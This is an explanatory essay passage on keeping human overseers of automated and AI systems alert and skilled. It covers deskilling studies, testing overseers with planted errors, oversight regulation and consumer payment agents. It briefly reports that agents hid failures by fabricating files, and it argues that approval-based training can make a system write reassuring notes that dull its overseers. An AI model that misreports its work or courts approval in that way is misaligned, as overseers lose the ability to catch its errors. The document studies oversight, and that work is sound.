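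## Keeping overseers alert, skilled and free to object

When an automatic limit halts the invoice system, somebody has to find the fault and pay the urgent bills by hand. A clerk who paid invoices for ten years before the company bought the system can probably do it. After five years of watching the system pay them, the same clerk may be slower and less sure, and a colleague hired in the meantime may never have paid an invoice.

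Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, traced this problem to the way engineers design automatic plants. They regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. But manual skill fades without use, and the better the automation works, the fewer chances operators get to practise. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and swings either side of the target. An expert who has only monitored for years may perform like a novice again, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Operators take over mainly when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

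Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She also pointed out that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator can't redo the calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

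### Bias, complacency and lost skill

Suppose the invoice system marks a fraudster's bank account as "verified". A clerk with automation bias notices that the letter announcing the new account misspells the supplier's name, but approves the payment because of the label. A complacent clerk never opens the letter. A deskilled clerk reads it carefully but can no longer recognise a forgery. The log records the same approval in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Telling clerks to be more careful might reduce complacency, but it won't restore a lost skill.

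Automation bias can affect experts who have been trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

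Both groups had ChatGPT, so the difference between them combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that separates the two effects. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without any advice.

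Some evidence on complacency comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that Troya and colleagues found users' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. This could just mean that users were looking efficiently, and it does harm only if the software misses something the doctor would otherwise have seen. Experiments that vary the machine's reliability give stronger evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

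### Skill with the software switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling also comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced detection software. They compared procedures performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

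This was an observational study, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. The two periods involved different patients, and the season or the reasons for their examinations may have changed. If doctors tended to use the software for patients more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The result held after a statistical adjustment, but that can correct only for recorded differences.

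Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies: first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

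The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last, so the trial found no deskilling, but it was too small to rule deskilling out. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

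The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were using the software on other patients during the same months, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. A doctor who moves to a hospital without AI would then recover, but that would not help patients whose doctor uses the software every day and has to manage without it when it breaks down.

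### What knowledge of AI does

A company might hope to prevent over-reliance on AI by hiring people who understand it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how such knowledge affects reliance among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

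The researchers combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from AI. The chance was 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident and more knowledge corrects this. However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since half of the advice was meant to be right. The result for the highest scores is also based on few people, because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

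Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and also measured errors. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. When only the rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing.

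Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets did much better in the practice rounds. Once the researchers took the group into account, people's scores for knowledge of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice, so general knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be what protected the cadets. Together with the result for the 44 physicians, this is a reason to doubt that a general course on AI makes someone a good overseer.

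### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, arguing that overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people rely on shortcuts, such as trusting text because it is fluent. Each shortcut takes away a chance to practise looking for evidence or considering other explanations, and people get worse at both without practice. Approval fatigue speeds up this decline, and newcomers may never acquire the skills at all.

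The paper only collects findings from other studies, and some of them are only distantly related to oversight. For example, one study measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about whether a clerk gets worse at spotting fraud.

Its most original argument is that training a system on people's approval can weaken their oversight. Developers often treat approval as a sign that a system has done well. Suppose the invoice system sometimes writes "Details checked, ready to pay" and sometimes "New account since yesterday, nobody has confirmed it". A tired clerk approves the first note at once and holds the payment after the second. If the developer retrains the system on approvals, it will write more notes like the first. The clerk then sees fewer reasons to stop and checks even less, so the approvals used in the next round of training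 are a less reliable sign of good work. This happens, even if nobody intends it, whenever getting approval is easier than getting the payment right.

Mitchell and colleagues support parts of this loop with research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them more than other people would, and agents hid their failures, for instance by making up files. They present the whole loop as a possibility and don't show it in a working product. A developer can weaken the loop by training on later outcomes, such as whether the right supplier received the money, which is a better signal than whether a clerk clicked "approve".

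The paper answers three objections, with mixed success. One is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long task. This shows that oversight is harder than searching, but not that people can't learn it. The Norwegian trial partly supports the objection, since it found no lasting loss of skill. But people can also adapt by checking less. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of programmers had become less careful over time.

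Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no screen can relieve a tired person. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* supports the first point, reporting that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias. Still, a good tool can make a large difference. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, fuller prompts greatly reduced unsafe approvals.

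In a three-month study by Faas and colleagues, university tutors reviewed an AI assistant's conversations. They found the work repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. Of the features the researchers added in the ninth week, the tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing examples with each other. Neither feature gave them a standard for how the assistant ought to behave. One tutor realised that they had criticised the assistant for opposite things in two conversations. Somebody in charge had to set the standard. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the researchers did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught.

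The last objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on people's preferences can't produce it if those people are tired or easily flattered. This is a convincing reply to the claim that oversight can end now, but a less convincing one to the more modest claim that software can take over much of the checking. Claude Code's automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, without being perfectly aligned. But Bainbridge's irony applies here too, because if software handles the easy cases, people are left with rare and difficult ones and get little practice at them.

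### Practice, rest and training

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Some operators evidently wanted to work by hand. At one plant she knew, the staff switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. The clerk could practise by paying ten invoices a day without the system and then comparing the results.

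The Polish doctors still performed hundreds of colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, but their detection rate fell. If the fall was real, occasional unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Bainbridge pointed out that people learn from seeing the effects of their actions, which suggests adding feedback to unaided work, but neither colonoscopy study tested planned practice with feedback.

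Breaks and rotation are recommended because of an old finding that attention fades within about half an hour of uneventful watching. The evidence is strong for watching dials and probably applies to watching a payment queue, though Mitchell and colleagues cite no trial with overseers of AI agents. But rotation also means that each incoming overseer needs time to catch up. Bainbridge noted that operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. If each clerk needs 15 minutes to catch up before a half-hour watch, the company pays for 45 minutes of work to get 30 minutes of supervision. Frequent rotation therefore suits jobs in which an overseer can understand each case on its own.

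Training people on a system's typical errors is more promising than a general course, because they learn where to look. The clerk could study real altered invoices, including some that the system accepted. Bainbridge warned that learning to recognise known faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones, so they also need to practise working out what is wrong from incomplete information. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they learn the least from daily work.

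Overseers can also learn mistakes from the system they review. Some of the tutors enjoyed reading the assistant's conversations because they learned from them, but Faas and colleagues warn that this can make an overseer's judgement depend on the system. A new clerk should therefore learn to recognise a valid invoice from experienced colleagues before seeing how the system classifies one.

### Freedom to object

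Even an alert and skilled clerk may let a bad payment through if stopping it is bad for the clerk. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing an overseer who does not benefit when the system's work is approved, and dropping targets that reward speed over scrutiny. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight has to be an explicit assignment, with time and resources set aside for it. These recommendations rest more on reasoning about incentives than on experiments. The reasoning is strong, and the burden of following it is small compared with the harm from a serious error, but a small company may not have a second person to do the job. A programmer who uses an agent to meet a deadline also oversees it, and gains from approving its work.

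Rare errors make objecting harder. If 4% of payments to changed accounts are wrong, a clerk who phones every such supplier will find nothing wrong in 24 calls out of 25. At ten minutes each, those 24 calls take four hours, and they seem pointless to a manager who counts payments per day. The remaining call may save $20,000. A rule that protects the clerk only when an objection is right would discourage most of the calls needed to find the fraud. The clerk's authority to stop a payment has to cover the 24 honest suppliers as well, as long as the clerk had a sensible reason to check.

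## Testing whether oversight works

A clerk with full authority to phone 25 suppliers can still miss a forged letter, and the company may not find out until the real supplier asks for its money. Until then, good and bad oversight look alike, because in both cases someone sits at the desk and the payments go out. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that having someone oversee an AI agent doesn't make the oversight reliable. To find out whether the clerk catches errors, the company has to know where some of them are, and the simplest way to know is to plant some.

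### What to measure

The company can slip an altered invoice into the clerk's queue and have the bank block the payment in case the clerk approves it. The share of planted errors that the clerk stops estimates the catch rate. Anthropic used this method when it tested 1,053 people with a dangerous command. The company also needs invoices it has confirmed are correct so that it can measure the rate of wrong overrides, which is the share of these invoices that the clerk stops.

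Response time shows whether the clerk could act before the money left. Comparing review times for easy and hard cases also helps. A clerk who spends eight seconds each on a repeat order for paper and a changed bank account is probably not reading the second one, although an expert may spot some problems quickly. The clerk should also give a reason for each stop, because someone who rejects the altered invoice because the total looked high has caught it by luck.

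The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in 2026. The checklist recommends planting anomalies regularly, recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, and analysing every override. It also suggests auditing a sample of past decisions, for example 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable ones. The Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues suggests comparing the AI system's performance with and without oversight, which would reveal an overseer who corrects many errors but introduces just as many.

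### The approval rate

Approval rates can't distinguish perfect oversight from useless oversight. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are bad. If one clerk stops exactly those 100 and another stops 100 at random, about one of which is bad, both clerks approve 99% of payments.

Some regulators have nevertheless treated frequent agreement as a warning sign. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. Green objects that people often override algorithms for the worse. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates. A sudden change in how often reviewers agree with the system is worth investigating, but setting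 a target for that rate makes little sense.

### Skill and suspicion

A clerk can catch more bad payments by getting better at recognising them or by stopping more payments. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues use to describe monitoring, distinguishes between these. It assumes that bad payments look more suspicious to the clerk on average than good ones, but with some overlap. The clerk stops every payment above a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion levels of good and bad payments, measured in standard deviations.

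To calculate d′, each rate is converted into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve. If the clerk stops 60% of bad payments and 10% of good ones:

**d′ = z(60%) − z(10%) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5**

A d′ of zero would mean that the clerk can't tell good payments from bad. Now suppose that a manager tells the clerk to be more careful, and the clerk becomes more suspicious without becoming any more skilled. With the same d′, catching 90% of bad payments means stopping 40% of good ones. The table applies both criteria to 10,000 payments, of which 1% are bad, using the earlier costs of $20,000 for a bad payment and $500 for a wrong override:

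| | Original criterion | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Bad payments stopped | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Good payments stopped | 990 of 9,900 | 3,960 of 9,900 |
| Share of stops that were right | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Losses prevented | $1,200,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Cost of wrong overrides | $495,000 | $1,980,000 |

With the original criterion, only about 6% of the payments the clerk stops are bad, because good payments are so much more common. The clerk still saves the company $705,000, before wages. The more suspicious clerk catches 50% more bad payments but costs the company $180,000 overall. Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because the original clerk is right about 89.7% of payments, while someone who approved everything would be right about 99%.

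The best criterion also depends on what the system reports. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with a classifier should use two criteria, requiring less evidence to act when the classifier has raised an alert than when it has not.

A test made up only of planted errors would overrate any reviewer, human or machine, who rejects nearly everything. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Together, the models caught at least 99% of the errors. But when the recommendations came with more detailed accounts of how they had been checked, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Two of the five models barely changed, and people may react differently to such accounts.

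### How many errors to plant

If the clerk catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The ranges below use Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions:

| Result of the test | 95% range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% |

A clerk who catches all 50 planted errors in a test might still miss up to 6% of errors. If the clerk misses a share m of errors, the chance of catching all n in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 planted errors, all of them caught.

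These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Fifty copies of one forged letter mostly test whether the clerk recognises that letter. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgments from only 19 tasks, so they grouped the judgments by task when calculating uncertainty.

Waiting for real errors would take too long. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, it takes about 50,000 payments to get 50 errors, and the company may never discover the ones the clerk missed. The company can plant errors instead, but planting too many would probably make the clerk unusually alert. In a month with 10,000 payments and ten real errors, adding 50 would make errors six times as common. Adding five a month would be more realistic, but reaching 50 would take ten months. A company can run a quick test first, treat the result as optimistic, and then continue at the slower rate.

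### Writing the arrangement down

Before testing overseers, an organisation has to establish which problems each overseer is supposed to catch. The template by Gaube and colleagues is a form for recording this. The first part covers the task, the AI system and its known failures, the people who use it and their organisation. The second covers the oversight role, its tools, staff and reporting lines. The last covers how each overseer monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes.

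Their hiring case describes an illustrative employer whose applicants record answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the recordings and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%, and a hiring manager uses the scores to choose whom to invite. Under known failures, the form records that poor audio leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and that this can lower their scores. The form divides the oversight as follows:

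| | Hiring manager | Technician | Compliance officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | Audio quality, accents and transcription errors for each applicant | Shifts in scores between groups over time | Problems that the others report |
| Can intervene by | Ignoring the score and assessing the applicant | Warning the others or stopping the software | Warning the others, stopping the software or proposing a fix |

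This division creates a risk that neither of two overseers would take responsibility. For instance, the manager could assume that the technician's dashboard will reveal bad transcriptions, while the technician assumes that the manager is checking each recording. The compliance officers wouldn't check the transcriptions either, because they assess only what the others report. Gaube and colleagues conclude that the roles and accountability need clearer definitions.

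Another weakness of the completed form is that all the overseers intervene at their own discretion. The manager has a tool that warns of transcription errors, but no error rate at which to set the score aside. The employer could require the manager to watch the recording whenever more than one word in ten is wrong. It could then test the rule by planting two recordings of the same good answers, one clear and one noisy, and checking whether the manager notices that the noisy recording's score is too low.

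### Oversight that exists only on paper

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes several cases in which people had a formal role but little effect. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded a high number of notices. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

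Other easily checked warning signs are that nobody can name an occasion when an overseer stopped the system, that review times stay the same when the caseload doubles, and that approving takes one click while overriding requires a written reason and a supervisor's consent. Green lists such requirements among the measures worth evaluating, since they might prevent careless overrides, but they also make approving easier than overriding. An organisation could reduce this imbalance by also requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals.

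A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains that, under the ICO's updated guidance, a reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the system's output and be able to challenge or override it. These conditions are sensible, but a reviewer could meet them all and still catch very few errors.

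*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests of this kind. An auditor can easily confirm that a stop button exists or that overseers have attended a course. Testing whether overseers detect errors takes expertise and money, the results may not apply elsewhere, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes. One solution the paper suggests is to use a checklist first and test if its results are unclear. But the Polish job centres could easily have ticked "advisers can override". Where the stakes are high, an organisation should therefore test its overseers even if the checklist result looks clear.

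### When people work to the measure

If a company requires clerks to override 5% of payments, they can meet the target by stopping legitimate ones. If it rewards them for catching planted errors, they may learn to recognise them by a shared feature, such as the same forged letterhead. If it penalises fast reviews, they can leave an invoice open without reading it.

Law can create similar incentives. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that this requirement may encourage providers to design systems that lead overseers to overcorrect. They add that overcorrecting may fit the Act's aim of reducing risk better than correcting too little. Whether it does depends on how much harm is done by wrong overrides, which turned a saving into a loss in the payment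 example.

Measurement can also become surveillance, because a log of every pause and reason is a detailed record of someone's working day. Test results are also a poor basis for ranking people. If one clerk catches nine of ten planted errors and another catches seven, their true catch rates could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98% and from 40% to 89%, so the difference may well be chance. It is fairer and more informative to tell staff that tests take place, report results for the whole team and use them to improve the job. The EDPS similarly recommends looking for the causes of failures instead of a scapegoat. However, a clerk who misses ten planted errors in a row should not be the only safeguard against fraud.

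### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None required agencies to test how well people and the algorithm worked together before using it.

He argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies call for. Second, as a result, the promise of oversight makes a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt, and when it causes harm, the blame falls on front-line staff instead of the officials who chose it and the companies that sold it. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had said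 the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if a score isn't allowed to change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the worry about the score's errors.

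Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show that any planned human oversight works. The evidence on oversight would come from experiments, usually with members of the public first and then with the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and monitoring would continue after the system was introduced. One of his models for this approval is a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

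### The case for imperfect oversight

Green acknowledges that better design could improve oversight and cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues also describe the evidence as mixed. In some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when a system proposed a short set of answers for them to choose from. Because so many laws require oversight, Sterz and colleagues think it is worth working out what makes it effective.

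An overseer who makes many mistakes can also be worth having. The clerk with the original criterion missed 40% of bad payments and was wrong about 94% of the payments they stopped, but still saved the company money. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, argues that the unreliability of AI doesn't by itself justify human oversight, because someone still has to show that involving a person improves the result. The same standard applies to removing the person. Green doesn't want to leave algorithms unsupervised either, so the dispute is mainly about who has to supply the evidence, and when.

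Later work has developed Green's criticism more than it has refuted it. The EDPS mentions an experiment in which 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than discriminatory ones. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They note that some European data protection rights cover only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so adding a nominal reviewer can take those rights away. They advise asking what effect the person has and whether any work demonstrates it. If the person has no evident effect, they consider humanwashing likely. That is a good rule for judging a seller's claims, but sometimes the evidence is missing only because nobody has run a test.

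The EDPS accepts part of Green's argument but keeps human oversight. It treats oversight as one of several safeguards, and in its checklist it warns against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. However, Green wants a duty to show evidence first, which the checklist doesn't create because it is a tool for self-assessment.

Under such a duty, if a system makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist, people would go on receiving worse decisions while the agency gathers evidence. But a first test need not take long. Ten officials could each review 100 old benefit claims, five of them with planted errors. At ten minutes a claim, this would take about 170 hours of staff time, plus the work of designing the test and interpreting the results. That is a reasonable amount of work for a system that will decide tens of thousands of claims.

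Such a test can't address Green's most basic objection, that some systems would be unjust even if they and their overseers never made a mistake. He includes police use of facial recognition among these, and argues that better oversight would only make it harder to oppose. He therefore proposes that agencies consider whether to ban a use outright before they consider who would oversee it.

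## Personal use: shopping assistants, cars and insulin pumps

A government agency can test its overseers before it adopts a system, but nobody does this for a household. Someone who asks an assistant to order coffee, lets a car steer or wears an insulin pump is both the user and the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues describe this double role among users of AI agents, who pursue their own goal while also giving permissions, checking the agent's choices and trying to foresee the effects. Consumers have some advantages over an agency clerk, because they know what they want and their own money or health is at stake.

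### Confirming a purchase

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, pay with a user's stored card. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* explains that the user reviews the items and the total cost, then approves the purchase with a face scan or fingerprint. A payment token replaces the card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the number. OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance.

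Other shops already offer looser arrangements. In October, Walmart announced separate profiles for customers' agents. According to *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, the customer approves every purchase by default but can let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Amazon's assistant can put the customer on the loop. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* reports that the assistant can buy an item automatically when its price falls to a level the customer chose, and that the customer then has 24 hours to cancel.

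Agents still make enough mistakes to justify a check. Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* describes a test in which Visa gave shopping tasks to 22 AI models from 12 developers. The models failed in about 43% of attempts. In more than half of those failures, or more than a fifth of all attempts, the agent bought a product that didn't meet the user's requirements.

A confirmation screen helps only if the user can see the mistake on it. A photograph and a price will show that the assistant chose a red shirt instead of a blue one, but not that a charger doesn't fit the user's laptop. The screen would be better if it listed the user's requirements next to the product's details. Approval fatigue is less of a danger here than in programming, because most people buy only a few things a week and are spending their own money.

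Surveys differ on how much checking people want. In one by the advertising agency Croud, 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without approving that purchase. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports a survey by the identity company Okta in which 31% said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without review, and 41% wouldn't do so at all. Both results may be right, since Croud's respondents were most comfortable with groceries and household essentials, and someone can be happy to delegate those but still want to choose their own laptop.

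### What the user signs

Suppose a shopper asks for a navy blue T-shirt and an AI agent buys a red one. Serge Elkiner, who manages the payment platform Paze, told Payments Dive that neither the bank nor the shop has a record of what the shopper asked for. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, is meant to create that record.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two digitally signed permissions, called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it.

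If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs its contents and price. A trusted screen shows the purchase to the user, who confirms their identity and signs both mandates. The screen has to run ordinary, predictable software, because a language model might describe the basket wrongly. A hash, a short code calculated from the basket, links the payment to it. If anyone changes the item or price afterwards, the hashes no longer match and the payment fails.

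If the user will be absent, they sign limits in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent must repeat back what it expects to buy, and the user must confirm it. Later the agent fills the basket and signs for the purchase with its own digital key. The shop and the payment companies then check the basket and the payment against the user's limits.

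AP2's designers treat the agent as a potential attacker, so these checks also run in ordinary code outside the model. If a shop can't tell whether a basket meets the limits, it can return an error and bring the user back to approve it, as AP2's *Flow Examples* explains. Afterwards, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user agreed to, but not of anything the user meant and didn't specify. The protocol leaves disputes for others to settle.

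### A standing order for coffee

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set on payments. Suppose someone wants an agent to buy a bag of coffee every month, starting in January. They sign a mandate for one order a month, at $20 to $40 each, from either of two shops, with a total of $360 for the year. The limits would work like this:

| What the agent tries to buy | Result |
|---|---|
| The usual coffee for $34 from a permitted shop | Goes through |
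| The usual coffee for $46 | Fails, because it is above the price cap |
| A bag for $9 | Fails, because it is below the minimum and may be a sample |
| The usual coffee for $30 from another shop | Fails, because the shop isn't on the list |
| A second bag in the same month | Fails, because the mandate allows one order a month |
| Decaffeinated coffee for $34 from a permitted shop | Passes every payment limit |

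The mandate also limits the yearly total to $360. At $34 a bag, ten orders cost $340 and an eleventh would bring the total to $374, so the orders stop in November. The user may find this annoying, but no fault in the agent can cost them more than the limit.

To keep the agent from buying decaffeinated coffee, the user could name the exact product in the checkout mandate. They could also rely on a cancellation period, but the payment mandate doesn't define one, so the shop or the agent's provider would have to offer it. If the shop holds each order for 24 hours and messages the user immediately, someone who reads their messages every evening has time to cancel. Someone on a ten-day hike would miss the deadline, but a bag of the wrong coffee is a tolerable loss. Requiring approval before the purchase makes more sense for a nonrefundable $900 ticket.

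### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

In the United States, whether the law limits a user's losses from an AI agent's payments depends partly on how the user paid. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that if a consumer gives an agent bank account credentials, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorised, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The legal caps on losses from unauthorised transfers, which start at $50 according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, would then not protect the consumer.

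Credit cards offer more protection. An agent's purchase will probably still count as authorised, but the cardholder can dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. In practice the shop then bears the loss. Some shops try to avoid this through their terms, such as Best Buy, which treats a purchase by a customer's agent as the customer's own. Realtid reports that American Express and Stripe offer some cover for agents' mistakes.

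It is less clear whether the user can recover the money from the company that provides the agent. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with an hour to change planes. The ticket meets every condition the user set, but the passenger has to clear customs and check their bags again in that hour. The user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. The outcome would depend on what the user told the agent, how the agent processed it and what records exist, so users have good reason to keep a record of their instructions.

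A user who stops trusting an agent should tell the bank, because deleting the app may not end their responsibility for the agent's payments. Goodwin notes that they generally remain responsible until the bank learns that the user has withdrawn permission.

In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Breaking consumer law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In one of the guidance's examples, a comparison service's agent has to find deals that match the customer's criteria. This suggests that a company offering a shopping agent would have a similar duty, although the guidance doesn't discuss an agent that spends the customer's money.

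British regulators are still working on that question. Their joint forum warned in April that autonomous systems blur liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* notes that in October the forum published a statement on how existing law applies to personal agents.

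### Cars that need watching and cars that give notice

A shopper can usually correct a mistaken purchase hours later, but a driver may have only seconds to step in. Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and the most important step for the driver is from level 2 to level 3. A level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without being asked. A level 3 system drives by itself under set conditions, such as on a motorway, and gives notice before it hands back control. The driver can look away but must stay awake and in the seat.

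Product names can hide this difference. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Ford's BlueCruise are both level 2 systems. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, but they still have to watch the road.

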